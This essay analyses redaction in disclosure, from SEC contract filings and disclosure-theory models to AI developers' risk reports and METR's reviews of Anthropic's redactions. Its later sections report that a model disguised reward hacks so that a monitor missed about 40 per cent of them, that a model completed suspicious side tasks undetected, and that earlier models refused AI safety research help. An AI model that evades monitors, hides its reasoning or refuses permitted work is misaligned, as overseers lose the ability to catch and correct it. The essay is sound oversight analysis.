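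If SEC staff have doubts after reading the full text, they send a comment letter. They may ask why a term is not material, or whether the company keeps it private. The company can defend the redactions or file the contract again with fewer of them. If it is selling shares, it must settle these questions before it asks the SEC to let the sale go ahead. Baltz adds that staff may refer a company to the SEC's enforcement division if they think it broke the rules recklessly or on purpose.

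The SEC posts the initial request and a letter that closes the review, but not the staff's questions or the company's answers, so outsiders can tell that staff checked a contract but not what worried them. The SEC decided not to make companies explain why they had to restore text, partly because an explanation might "overemphasize the importance of the amended information". Investors can still compare the old and new versions to see which words the company restored. This is often the only public evidence of which redactions staff will not accept.

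### Why investors expect bad news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued, in separate papers, that buyers should treat withheld information as bad news. Suppose a company's contract is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1. Only the company knows the value, and it can either reveal it truthfully or say nothing. If every company said nothing, investors would pay the average, 0.5. Any company with a contract worth more than that would gain by revealing its value. Investors would then know that the remaining contracts were worth less than 0.5, and would pay only 0.25 for them. Companies with contracts worth between 0.25 and 0.5 would now also gain by revealing their value. This repeats at each lower price, until only a company with a worthless contract has no reason to reveal its value.

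This argument assumes that disclosure doesn't harm the company's business, that companies cannot lie, and that investors know the company has the information. Brackets in a contract meet the last condition because they prove that the missing text exists. But disclosure often does harm the business, because competitors can read the contract too.

Robert Verrecchia added this cost in a model he published in 1983. Call the cost c, and let t be the value at which a company does equally well by revealing or withholding. If it reveals, it is left with t − c. If it withholds, investors assume it has the average value of companies between 0 and t, and pay t/2. Setting the two equal gives t − c = t/2, so t = 2c. *Essays on Disclosure* (Verrecchia, 2001) surveys the research that followed.

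If disclosure costs 0.2, companies worth less than 0.4 stay silent, and investors price them at their average value, 0.2. A company worth 0.3 would have only 0.1 left after disclosing, so it accepts the price of 0.2 even though that undervalues it. A company worth 0.05 gets the same price, which overvalues it. Silence is still bad news on average, but much less so than in the original argument. Once the cost reaches 0.5, no company discloses and investors learn nothing from silence.

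Companies can exploit this by exaggerating how much disclosure would harm them, because investors who believe the harm would be large will be less suspicious of a redaction. The EMA deals with this by making companies explain how a competitor would use each passage they want to redact. The SEC's current rules don't require companies even to claim harm, so investors have to estimate it from what they know of the industry.

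### When some companies cannot speak

Ronald Dye in 1985, and Woon-Oh Jung and Young Kwon in 1988, considered a different reason for silence. In their models, a manager may have no information to disclose, and investors cannot tell whether a silent manager has none or is withholding it. The mathematics is the same if the manager has the information but cannot disclose it.

Let q be the probability that disclosure is impossible, and assume it is the same for good and bad contracts. Disclosure costs nothing for everyone else, and those companies reveal any value above a threshold t. The price of silence must equal t, or companies near the threshold would change their minds. Investors set this price at the average value of all the silent companies. A share q of all companies cannot speak, and these are worth 1/2 on average. A further share (1 − q)t could speak but prefer not to, and these are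 worth t/2 on average. Therefore:

t = [q/2 + (1 − q)t²/2] ÷ [q + (1 − q)t]

Solving this for t gives t = √q ÷ (1 + √q).

If q is 0.25, the threshold is 0.5 ÷ 1.5, or one third. Out of 100 companies, 25 cannot disclose. Of the other 75, a third have contracts worth less than one third, so another 25 choose not to disclose. Investors cannot tell the two groups apart, so they value both at one third. Contracts in the group that chose not to disclose are worth one sixth on average, so investors overvalue them by one sixth. Those in the group that had no choice are worth one half on average, so investors undervalue them by the same amount.

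Silence is more suspicious when obstacles to disclosure are rare. If q is 0.01, the threshold for disclosure falls to about 0.09, and ten companies in 100 stay silent, nine of them by choice.

An independent check would help the companies that really cannot disclose. If a trusted official certified them, investors would value them at one half, and companies that choose to stay silent could no longer pass for them. The formula also assumes that a company's inability to disclose is unrelated to how bad its news is. In an AI risk report this may be false, because the most alarming test results can also be the most dangerous to publish. Silence would then indicate worse news than the formula implies.

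### Evidence that investors notice

If companies redacted only immaterial information, a redaction should hardly affect the market for their shares. Verrecchia and Weber (2006), in *Redacted Disclosure*, tested this on contracts that companies had redacted with the SEC's permission. They looked at the gap between the prices at which dealers buy and sell a share. Dealers widen this gap when they fear a trading partner knows more than they do.

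The part of the gap that reflects this fear was larger when companies redacted. Fewer shares changed hands, and the market could absorb only smaller trades without a change in price. Companies in competitive industries and companies making losses were more likely to redact, while those issuing long-term debt were less likely to. The link with competition suggests that companies were protecting trade secrets. The link with losses is harder to interpret, because a struggling company may have poor contract terms to hide but may also be more vulnerable if a rival learns its prices.

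Redacting also seems to cost companies money when they first sell shares to the public. In *Redacting Proprietary Information at the Initial Public Offering*, Boone (2016) describes her study with Ioannis Floros and Shane Johnson of 2,199 companies that went public between 1996 and 2011. About 40 per cent had redacted at least one material agreement.

The researchers measured underpricing, which is how far the share price rises above the offer price on the first day of trading. A large rise means the company could have sold its shares for more. Average underpricing was about 21 per cent, and redaction was associated with roughly 7 percentage points more, after the researchers allowed for other known influences. For a company raising $100 million, that would give the first buyers about $7 million more in first-day gains. Redacting companies also took 13 days longer to go public, and for three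 years their share prices swung more than general market movements explained. The difference disappeared by the fourth year, as investors learned from the companies' actual results.

These findings fit the models fairly well. Investors can see the gap and pay less because of it, but they do not assume the worst, and 40 per cent of companies evidently think secrecy is worth the price. The study cannot show that the redactions caused all of the underpricing. Companies that redact are younger and spend more on research, which would make them harder to value even without redactions. The statistical controls reduce this problem but may not remove it.

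### Trade secrets or bad news

Boone and her co-authors favour the explanation that companies redact to protect valuable secrets. In the three years after going public, redacting companies had higher profits and faster sales growth than others in their industries. Their existing owners sold shares more slowly than owners of other companies, and the companies put off raising some of their money until investors knew them better. Owners hiding bad news would probably sell quickly, before it came out. This is good evidence that many redactions are honest, but it doesn't prove that secrecy made the companies successful, because companies with promising technology may both redact more and grow faster.

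*Do firms redact information from material contracts to conceal bad news?* (Bao, Kim and Su, 2022) found a less innocent pattern. To measure bad news that managers knew but had not announced, the researchers used the activity of short sellers, who borrow shares and sell them in the hope of buying them back at a lower price. Short sellers do a lot of research, and earlier studies had found that they often know the same things as managers. The researchers removed the part of short selling that had other explanations and treated the rest as a sign of hidden bad news.

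They then tested whether this measure worked. When it was high, share prices tended to do badly afterwards, insiders bought fewer shares than usual, and companies were more likely to have published accounts they later had to correct downwards.

Companies with a high measure in one quarter requested confidential treatment more often in the next, even after the researchers controlled for competition. The link was stronger where the chief executive had more to gain from a high share price, where lawsuits were less likely, and where large investors monitored the company less closely. The need to protect trade secrets would not easily explain this pattern on its own.

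Profits and share prices were weaker after requests that companies made when the measure was high, and stronger after requests made when it was low. This evidence suggests that companies redact for both reasons, and that an investor can get some idea of which is more likely by looking at what else is happening at the company.

In their summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog, the researchers mention that Tesla lost $955 million over two quarters of 2017 and made almost 3,000 redactions in the same period. The example is striking but weak evidence, because a carmaker preparing to mass-produce a new model also signs many contracts with prices that its rivals would like to know. Short selling is an imperfect measure too, because it might rise when a company faces a dangerous competitor and therefore has a legitimate reason to guard its contracts.

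### Insiders who can read the missing text

Company insiders, such as directors and executives, can read the redacted text that investors cannot, so their trades may show whether that text matters. Thompson, Urcan and Yoon studied contracts filed between January 2007 and April 2019 and found that insiders both bought and sold significantly more just after their company filed a redacted contract than after it filed a complete one. Share prices also took longer to reflect new information in the 253 trading days (about a year) after a redacted filing.

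Insiders would have had little reason to trade more if the redacted terms had been trivial, so the result suggests that at least some legally immaterial information was important in practice. This complicates enforcement of US law, which forbids insiders to trade on material information that the public does not have. When a company has declared that the redacted terms are not material, insiders who trade on them can cite that declaration in their defence, although a court might disagree with the company.

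But purchases and sales may have different motives. *To benefit or Signal?* (Bao, Gong and Su, 2025) studied contracts from July 2008 to December 2018 and found that after a redaction, insiders sold more heavily and for longer than they bought. They tended to buy only when the market had reacted badly to the filing, and these purchases were not profitable on average. Bao, Gong and Su think the buyers were trying to reassure investors. Insiders who buy after a redaction show confidence by risking their own money, but insider sales give investors a reason to worry.

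### More redactions after 2019

Companies redacted much more once they no longer had to apply to do so. Wilhelm and Byrne searched SEC filings for the standard phrases that accompany redactions and found an average of 2,635 redacted exhibits a year from 2012 to 2018. The number peaked at 4,968 in 2021 and was 4,247 in 2022, about 61 per cent above the 2012 to 2018 average. The number of contracts that companies filed did not grow nearly as fast. Redacted exhibits were equal to about 11 per cent of the main kinds of contract exhibit in 2018 and about 19 per cent in 2022.

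These are estimates, and some of the increase may come from the method, because the researchers had to use different search terms for the later years after the rules changed the standard phrases. Thompson and colleagues found a smaller rise of 23 per cent in the frequency of redaction. Both studies found an increase, as the two groups that opposed the rule had predicted.

An increase in redactions does not by itself show that companies are hiding more bad news. Applying to redact took money and time, so some companies probably published minor secrets instead. A small extension of Verrecchia's model shows the effect. If disclosure costs 0.2 and silence costs 0.05 in legal fees, companies worth less than 0.3 stay silent, and their average value is 0.15. Without the legal fees, the threshold rises to 0.4 and the average to 0.2. More companies redact, but each redaction is a weaker sign of trouble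 because the additional companies are worth more.

The evidence only partly fits this account. SMU Cox reports that the companies most likely to start redacting after the change were profitable, spent heavily on research and filed many contracts, and such companies plausibly have secrets to protect. Thompson and colleagues also found no further slowing in how fast share prices absorbed information. But the extra trading by insiders after a redaction increased, which is hard to explain if the new redactions covered only minor details. The pandemic disrupted markets in the same years, so it is hard to tell how much of this increase the rule caused.

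The old approval figures give a rough idea of what the SEC gave up. Staff required changes to 11 per cent of applications from 2014 to 2018. If they would have required changes to the same share of the exhibits that companies redacted in 2022, more than 460 contracts now contain redactions that staff would have narrowed. The true number could be lower, because staff still challenge some redactions, or higher, because companies that expect no review may be less careful. I think Jackson was right about the direction of the change, although nobody has shown that investors lost more than companies saved.

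### Getting round a redaction

An outsider may be able to get the redacted text from the SEC after a confidential treatment order expires. While the order is in force, it protects the SEC's copy of the contract from requests under the Freedom of Information Act. The orders are public, so an analyst can note the expiry date and request the full text as soon as it passes. By then the information may be up to ten years old. A price that old is of little use for valuing the company today, but it can show whether the company described the contract honestly at the time.

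Companies can keep a contract's redactions in place when a confidential treatment order is about to expire. If the order is less than three years old, the company can use a one-page form to extend it by three, five or ten years. If the order is older, the company can submit a full new application, or it can refile the contract with the same redactions under the 2019 rules without giving reasons. The SEC staff expect that many companies, perhaps most, will prefer to refile. A refiled redaction has no expiry date, so the public exhibit may never be complete.

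Refiling does not by itself remove the old copy from the SEC's files, and an outsider can still request it. If the company objects, the outcome depends on the same questions of confidentiality and foreseeable harm as in Seife's case against the FDA. The older the information, the harder it is to argue that disclosure would do harm.

This route usually doesn't work for contracts that companies redacted under the 2019 rules, because the SEC seldom holds a full copy. Most companies have stopped applying for orders, so the supply of old contracts that outsiders can obtain this way will gradually run out.

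A term that one company redacts from a contract may be visible in the other party's filing. If both companies have listed shares, both may have to file the contract, and their lawyers may redact it differently. The law can require this, because a term may be material to one company and immaterial to the other. Suppose a small biotechnology firm licenses its only drug to a large manufacturer that sells hundreds of drugs. The royalty rate will determine most of the small firm's income, so that firm may have to publish the rate, while the manufacturer could reasonably redact it. Investors can therefore check the smaller company's copy for terms missing from the larger company's.

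Readers can also combine two partly redacted copies of the same contract to recover what each leaves out. In another invented case, a supplier redacts only the quantity from its copy, and its customer redacts only the price per unit. An analyst with both copies can multiply price by quantity to get the contract's total value, which each company thought it had kept secret.

Breheny and colleagues advise companies to coordinate with the other party so that all public copies of a contract have the same redactions. If a redacted term becomes public, the company may have to file a corrected version that includes it. Many contracts require a company to show its planned redactions to the other party before it files. Differences between copies are therefore most likely in older contracts, in filings made in a hurry and in documents that one party files with a different authority.

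An analyst can sometimes calculate a redacted term without finding another copy of the contract. If a company redacts its royalty rate but reports $12 million in royalties from a partner, and the partner reports $150 million in sales of the product, the average rate was 8 per cent. The contract might set a lower rate for early sales and a higher one for later sales, so this is only an estimate of its terms, but it may be enough to test the company's claim that the deal is unusually generous.

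## What AI developers may redact from risk reports, and what they have redacted

A company that redacts a contract for US investors follows one set of federal rules, while AI developers redact under several state laws, a voluntary European code and policies they write themselves. The laws mostly cover documents shorter than a full risk report, so the developers' own policies still determine much of what the public can read.

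### California asks for a reason but not for approval

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to companies that train AI models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. Each time one of these larger companies releases a new model, it must also publish a transparency report with summaries of its risk assessments.

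The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lets a developer redact these documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. The developer must describe "the character and justification" of the redaction, as far as it can without defeating the redaction's purpose, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

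The law does not say how detailed the description must be. Suppose a developer removes two paragraphs about a weakness in its filters. If it writes only "redacted for public safety", it justifies the redaction but does not describe the character of the missing text. It could instead write, "We removed two paragraphs on a weakness that we found in testing and have not fully fixed, because they would help attackers." Readers would then know that the missing text counts against the safety claim. The developer might object that this description invites attackers to look for the weakness, and the law might let it say less for that reason.

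Nobody has to approve the developer's reason for a redaction before publication, whereas EMA staff must approve a drug company's justification table. The developer also does not have to send the unredacted text to anyone. The five-year rule at least preserves the evidence in case the state's Attorney General, who enforces the law, later investigates. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the companies that have to publish a framework.

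A larger gap in the law is that it regulates redactions but requires only summaries in the transparency report, so a developer can leave out a worrying result without marking the omission. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A summary that left out a decisive test result might break this rule. But unlike the SEC, which forbids companies to omit material information from a redacted contract, California has no such explicit ban for AI developers.

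### Risks inside the company stay confidential

Large developers in California must also assess the catastrophic risk from models they use internally and send summaries of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. The office must restrict access to staff who need the information. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so someone who wants them can't use that law to sue and make the office give reasons for withholding them. Seife could do that with the FDA, though he failed to get the passages he wanted.

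An earlier version of the bill would have made developers publish risk assessments of internal models. Lawmakers switched to confidential summaries, a change that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists among those made to address opponents' concerns. They also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and lowered the maximum penalty, which had been $10 million.

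The switch affects two of the four dangers in Anthropic's February report, automated research and sabotage by AI models. Both can arise inside a developer before it releases anything to the public. The state will receive regular information about them, but the public will depend on what developers choose to publish.

### New York, Europe and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act originally had stronger rules on access. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the 2025 version required developers to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. They could publish their safety protocols "with appropriate redactions". The state's Attorney General and homeland security division could have seen the unredacted protocol on request, according to *Guide to the RAISE Act*.

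Governor Kathy Hochul approved New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers bring it closer to California's law, according to Davis Polk. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The public will get frameworks and transparency reports much like California's. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* says that a new office in the Department of Financial Services, rather than the Attorney General, will receive developers' safety reports. Those reports may not include the unredacted text of the documents developers publish, but the office can make rules and might use them to specify what developers must submit.

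The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives the regulator much better access to risk reports. Companies can voluntarily follow the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A company that signs the safety chapter gives the European Commission's AI Office a report on each of its most advanced models by the time the model goes on the European market. The company may redact this report only if national security law requires it.

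The public gets much less under the code. The company publishes a summary only as far as needed to assess or reduce the risk, and may remove anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The code does not require it to mark what it removes. Like the EMA, the AI Office can read full reports, but it reads them to supervise companies, while EMA staff read them partly to decide what the public may see. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

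Illinois is the only one of the three states to require independent audits. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), large developers must have one every year starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed the bill, says that auditors get unredacted material under security protocols. Their reports cover whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, any material departures from it, the auditors' methods and how the auditors managed conflicts of interest.

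The developer controls how much of the audit others can read. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, the developer has 30 days to publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report. It also sends a redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency, and keeps the full version while the model is in use and for five years afterwards. If the auditor criticises a safeguard and the developer redacts that passage, state officials have to ask for the full version or rely on the auditor's overall conclusion.

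A compliance audit also covers less than readers of a risk report probably want to know, because a developer could follow its framework exactly and still be wrong about how dangerous its models are.

| Rule | What the public gets | Who else gets access |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force) | A framework and a transparency report, with a description of redactions | The state gets confidential summaries about internal use |
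| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | A framework and a transparency report | A new state office gets developers' safety reports |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | A summary, where necessary to assess or reduce risk | The AI Office gets the full model report |
| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | A summary of the audit and a redacted audit report | The auditor sees unredacted material, and state officials get the redacted audit report |

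### Anthropic's own redaction rules

California's redaction rule covers documents that a developer publishes to comply with the state's law, so it may not cover risk reports that a company publishes voluntarily. Anthropic says that its February report may meet some regulatory requirements and that the company will use separate documents for the rest. The company therefore redacts its risk reports mainly under its own rules.

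Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk, took effect on 24 February and introduced regular risk reports. Version 3.4 followed on 8 July. Both versions allow Anthropic to redact a report to comply with the law or a contract, or to protect intellectual property, public safety or personal privacy. Both also state that other reasons are possible, whereas California permits redactions only on the grounds it lists.

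| | Version 3.0 (February 2026) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds for redaction | Four named grounds, with others possible | The same |
| Telling readers about redactions | No specific duty | Anthropic must disclose that each redaction exists and aim to give a brief reason |
| Staff who get the full text | All staff with regular clearance | At least 200 employees |
| Version for other regular-clearance staff | Does not arise, because they get the full text | A version with minimal redactions |
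| Outside review, where the policy requires it | At least one reviewer gets the report | Different reviewers can take different sections, as long as one of them sees each section |

The new duty to disclose redactions helps outside readers, because under version 3.0 Anthropic could have removed a paragraph without any sign of the removal and still followed its own policy. The duty to give reasons is weaker, because the company only aims to give them and warns that many will be "very high-level". The policy's list of changes also describes the duty to disclose redactions more loosely than the rule itself does. The list mentions disclosing "at a high level" that redactions exist, whereas the rule requires Anthropic to disclose each one.

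The change in internal circulation, by contrast, could weaken a check on redaction. Anthropic's policy relies partly on employees to object if the public version of a report hides too much, but after July many of them may have no full text to compare it with. Two hundred readers is still a lot, though the number is a fixed minimum and could become a smaller share of the staff as the company grows.

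Anthropic explains the change by saying that some information may be both material to its risk assessment and too sensitive to share with all regular staff. This concern is reasonable, because each additional reader makes a leak more likely. But it also means that the company expects to withhold information that matters to its conclusions. Anthropic's policy allows such redactions, which securities law does not, and relies on people with access to the full text to catch abuses.

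### When the policy requires an outside reader

Anthropic says it is working towards regular outside review, but its policy requires a full review only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". A report is significantly redacted if someone with only the public version could not meaningfully judge whether its conclusions are right.

Anthropic's leaders largely decide whether a report meets the second condition. The chief executive, the board or the officer responsible for the policy can declare a report significantly redacted. So can the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside management that chooses some of the company's directors. Since version 3.2 of the policy, the trust has also been able to request a review whether or not the report meets the two conditions, and it must approve the choice of reviewers. The policy lets Anthropic keep a review private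 if the trust requested it.

The capability condition is demanding. Under version 3.4, a model can meet it if Anthropic concludes that its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress reaches double its earlier rate, plausibly because of automation. Anthropic added in July that it would not count cases where AI greatly speeds up research but other factors keep overall progress constant. A review might therefore not be compulsory even when a report is too heavily redacted for the public to judge and AI is doing much of the company's research.

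Anthropic has gone beyond this minimum by giving METR access to several reports, but a company under commercial pressure could choose differently next time.

### The February report

Anthropic published its February 2026 report under version 3.0, before the duty to disclose redactions existed, but the report still marks them. Anthropic removed one entire appendix, which the table of contents lists as "7.7 [Appendix redacted]", and a footnote gives public safety as the reason. Anthropic also removed the appendix's title, so readers cannot tell from the notice what the appendix covers or which of the four risk verdicts depends on it. By California's standard, the notice gives the justification for the redaction but not its character.

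Another redaction, in a list of security controls, weakens the argument less. Anthropic says that a second employee must approve access to sensitive material such as model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. In a footnote, the company says it redacted some content there for public safety. Readers can still see what the control is and why it helps, and they know roughly what the missing detail concerns.

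In one passage of the report, Anthropic refers readers to Appendix 7.12 for details on the security of model weights. The appendices in the public version stop at 7.9, and the one on model weights is 7.8. Anthropic does not explain this mismatch in the report's notices.

The wrong number may be left over from an earlier draft in which the appendices were in a different order. But it could also come from a longer internal version with four more appendices before that one, and the public version marks only one appendix as redacted. The table of contents also skips from section 4.5.2.7 to 4.5.2.9 without explanation. Neither gap proves that Anthropic removed anything without disclosing it. The company says in its July policy that its previous risk report already met the new standard on disclosing redactions, and a short explanation of the numbering would make that easier to believe.

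### The Mythos Preview report

In April, Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that it had released only to a limited group of customers. The report examines whether the model might take harmful actions on its own, such as undermining safety research. Anthropic rated the risk as very low, but higher than for its earlier models.

According to the introduction, Anthropic removed text if it expected publication to increase the risk of misuse, or if publication would reveal commercially sensitive information to a degree "not justified by any commensurate public benefit". The second reason is narrower than California's ground for trade secrets, because Anthropic has to weigh its commercial interest against the value of the information to the public. The EMA also considers the public interest, but its staff can overrule a company,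 whereas Anthropic makes this judgment itself.

To reduce that problem, Anthropic gave the full text to an internal team whose job is to challenge the report, and to its technical employees more broadly. It said it would also give the text to some outside reviewers and ask all the reviewers whether the redactions were appropriate.

Anthropic says in four brief footnotes that it redacted "some content" to protect intellectual property. The footnotes are in the chapters on earlier models, training and the model's hidden reasoning. Three of them are attached to two places each, so together they mark seven places. The public cannot tell whether Anthropic removed a phrase or a page at each place. By contrast, the boxes in an EMA report show roughly how much text is missing.

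The position of these redactions matters more than their number. One follows the argument that Mythos Preview probably resembles earlier models closely enough for their safety record to count in its favour. Another follows the conclusion that the company's training tasks did not encourage the model to seek power. A third follows Anthropic's statement that it did not copy its safety tests for use in training. All three passages support the claim that the risk is very low, though the missing text may be technical detail that would help a competitor and has no bearing on that claim. By contrast, most of the commercial redactions that the EMA accepted covered details that readers seldom need when judging a drug's safety.

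There is also good evidence that Anthropic did not redact all of its bad news. It disclosed that a technical error had affected about 8 per cent of episodes in one stage of training. The error let the software that scored the model read the model's written reasoning. A model rewarded for reasoning that looks good may learn to hide what it is really doing. Anthropic said it did not know how much the error had changed the model's behaviour. It also said the same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6.

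The company also published a weakness in its monitoring. It tested whether its monitor could catch reward hacks, which are ways for a model to score well in training without doing the task properly. When Mythos Preview had up to 50 attempts to disguise each hack, the monitor rated about 40 per cent of the hacks below its threshold for a severe problem. Anthropic considered the test unrealistically hard because it does not train its models against the monitor.

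### Other developers mostly summarise

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have tended to publish shorter documents written for the public, without marked redactions. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, lets the company redact or summarise its test results and safeguards. OpenAI's staff write internal reports on what a model can do and how well the safeguards work, and the company publishes a separate system card that describes the model and its tests.

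Google DeepMind publishes similar documents called model cards. For Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it added a report on the dangers its safety framework covers. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a model card about six weeks later. Meta's April 2025 model card for Llama 4 briefly discusses weapons and cyberattacks.

Each of these documents describes a model or a family of models. None is comparable to Anthropic's February report, which assesses the risk from the company's activities as a whole and explains how its safeguards affect that risk. The examples are from 2025, and all four companies have since released newer models, so the examples show the form of these documents more reliably than each company's current practice.

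A summary can be easier to use than a long report full of gaps, and most readers will never open a 104-page report. But a developer that summarises does not have to show where it left something out. The FDA's comparison of its rejection letters with company press releases showed how much companies can leave out this way.

Marking redactions can therefore make a company look more secretive than its competitors. Readers of Anthropic's reports can list the gaps, ask about them and lower their confidence in the conclusions, whereas an unmarked summary shows no gaps even if its author withheld more. As long as developers may choose either form, those that mark their redactions will attract most of the questions, which gives the others a reason to keep writing summaries.

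## How reviewers with access to the full text judge the redactions

Readers of a redacted risk report want to know whether the missing text would change their minds. For Anthropic's reports, METR has been the outside reader best placed to tell them. It began its first official review of an unredacted version in August 2025 and has since published its opinion on several sets of redactions. It found little wrong with them, and its most serious criticism of Anthropic's evidence concerned a section with no redactions.

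### Four criteria

In 2025, while Anthropic was preparing a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, it asked METR to comment publicly on its planned redactions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) sets out four criteria for judging redactions, and METR used them again in March 2026 for the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6.

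| Criterion | What METR asks | METR's finding on the Opus 4.6 report |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | What kind of text did the company remove, and how much? | Five passages, each marked with a footnote |
| Stated justification | Does METR agree with the reason the company gives the public? | Broadly yes, but two of the five labels were imprecise |
| Balance of interests | Is the redaction a reasonable compromise between the company's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency? | Yes, though Anthropic could have published part of one passage |
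| Materiality | Does the missing text bear on any of METR's substantive disagreements with the report? | The missing text had no large influence on METR's conclusions |

Anthropic labelled four of the five redactions as protecting intellectual property. METR found that one of the four contained no intellectual property, though it was commercially sensitive. Anthropic labelled the fifth as protecting public safety, but METR would have preferred "public safety and operational security".

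These corrections affect how much a reader should trust a label. "Intellectual property" suggests a method that a rival could copy, while "commercially sensitive" could also cover a cost, a contract or a business plan. A reader who sees only "public safety" will assume that the redaction protects outsiders. The longer label would have shown that it also protects the company's own operations.

METR does not identify the mislabelled passage or the one that Anthropic could have published in part. Each redaction has its own footnote, so METR could probably have cited the relevant footnotes without revealing anything confidential. Readers know that one of four labels is wrong, but not which claim it affects. Under the EMA's procedure, staff could have made the company narrow the redaction before publication.

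The scope criterion is simple, but only someone with both versions can apply it. In the pilot, METR confirmed that Anthropic had marked every redaction where it occurred, which gave the public some assurance that there were no hidden cuts. A similar statement would settle whether the odd section and appendix numbers in Anthropic's February 2026 report are just editing mistakes.

### A redaction that mattered

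METR's materiality criterion is narrower than the test in securities law because it refers only to METR's disagreements with the report. If a redacted passage contains the only strong evidence for a claim and METR finds it convincing, the passage is not material to any disagreement. Yet members of the public who cannot read it have little reason to accept the claim.

Something similar happened in the pilot. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, based partly on an estimate of the increase in effective compute, the amount of computation that would be needed to reach the same performance with a fixed set of algorithms. Anthropic redacted the estimate, along with details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4.

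METR relied on redacted information when it agreed with Anthropic about the limits of Opus 4 and about whether the report's conclusions also applied to Opus 4.1. It recommended that Anthropic summarise what it had removed. In the final report, Anthropic disclosed that it had shared an estimate and some details of how the two models differ. METR thought it was appropriate to redact the underlying information, and said that these were the only redactions material to its assessment.

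METR therefore went beyond the wording of its own criterion and told readers about redacted evidence that supported its agreement. A company could not have made the same redaction in a securities filing, which must include material terms. Anthropic's readers instead got a description of the evidence and METR's opinion. But METR said it could not directly verify the estimates of effective compute, so its opinion here relied partly on what Anthropic told it.

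### What Anthropic told METR in private

For the Opus 4.6 review, Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions from METR. Some of the answers led METR to withdraw criticisms. For example, Opus 4.6 refused to help with AI safety research less often than earlier models had, and METR objected that Anthropic had not analysed why. Anthropic explained the cause in private, and METR dropped the objection. In its review, METR says that the matter is resolved but does not give the explanation.

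Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. In another answer to METR, it said that the experiments behind this claim had methodological problems and that the model's real performance was probably lower. Checking the five redactions would not have revealed these problems. The answer made METR a little less worried about that ability but a little more inclined to expect uncaught problems in Anthropic's other experiments.

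Anthropic also revised the report in response to METR's comments. METR's review of the 3 March version lists two fewer significant issues and six fewer minor ones than its review of the 11 February version. METR (2026) published both reviews and recommends the first, because it covers the report as METR originally received it. The first is more useful to outsiders, who can see from it what the company got wrong before METR checked. For the pilot, METR's published review gave only totals: 17 minor and 6 significant issues in an earlier version, and 9 minor and 3 significant in the final one.

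### A section with no redactions to assess

In May 2026 METR published its review of another part of Anthropic's February risk report, the section on automated research, where Anthropic had concluded that the risk of a catastrophe was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) states that Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on any specific redactions in the report. There were therefore no redactions for METR to judge against the four criteria.

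The public still could not see much of the evidence. The section relied on Anthropic's internal tests of research ability, its tracking of whether research was speeding up, and the survey of 16 technical staff. Anthropic published summaries of this material. METR found the summaries of the survey and the tracking generally consistent with the information it had received, but it did not examine whether Anthropic should have published more. A company can thus avoid criticism of its redactions by never putting the sensitive evidence in the report.

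The survey was the main evidence. According to the February report, none of the participants believed that Opus 4.6, given improvements to the software around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

Five of them had at first answered otherwise. As METR pointed out in March, Anthropic's system card recorded that three people thought a replacement was likely and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic contacted these five again and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

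METR's March review repeated the system card's claim that all five had changed their answers. For the later review, Anthropic gave METR the survey questions and more detail about the follow-up, which showed that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic thought this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted the response as a no. METR reported more accurately that, after the follow-up, 15 of the 16 participants put the chance below 50 per cent and the other did not directly answer.

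One answer in 16 would not normally decide the matter. But METR had already read an unredacted report that relied on the same survey and still missed the error. Anthropic made the mistake when summarising its records, so removing the redactions would not have exposed it. Le Noury and colleagues found a similar problem in Study 329, where even the full study report left out adverse events that doctors had recorded on the original forms.

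### The lowest possible answer

The answer options were a bigger problem than the missing answer. The most reassuring one was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". All 16 participants would choose it whether they all thought there was a 2 per cent or a 45 per cent chance that Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher, and Anthropic would report the same result. Of the two estimates, only 2 per cent would support a claim that the risk is very low.

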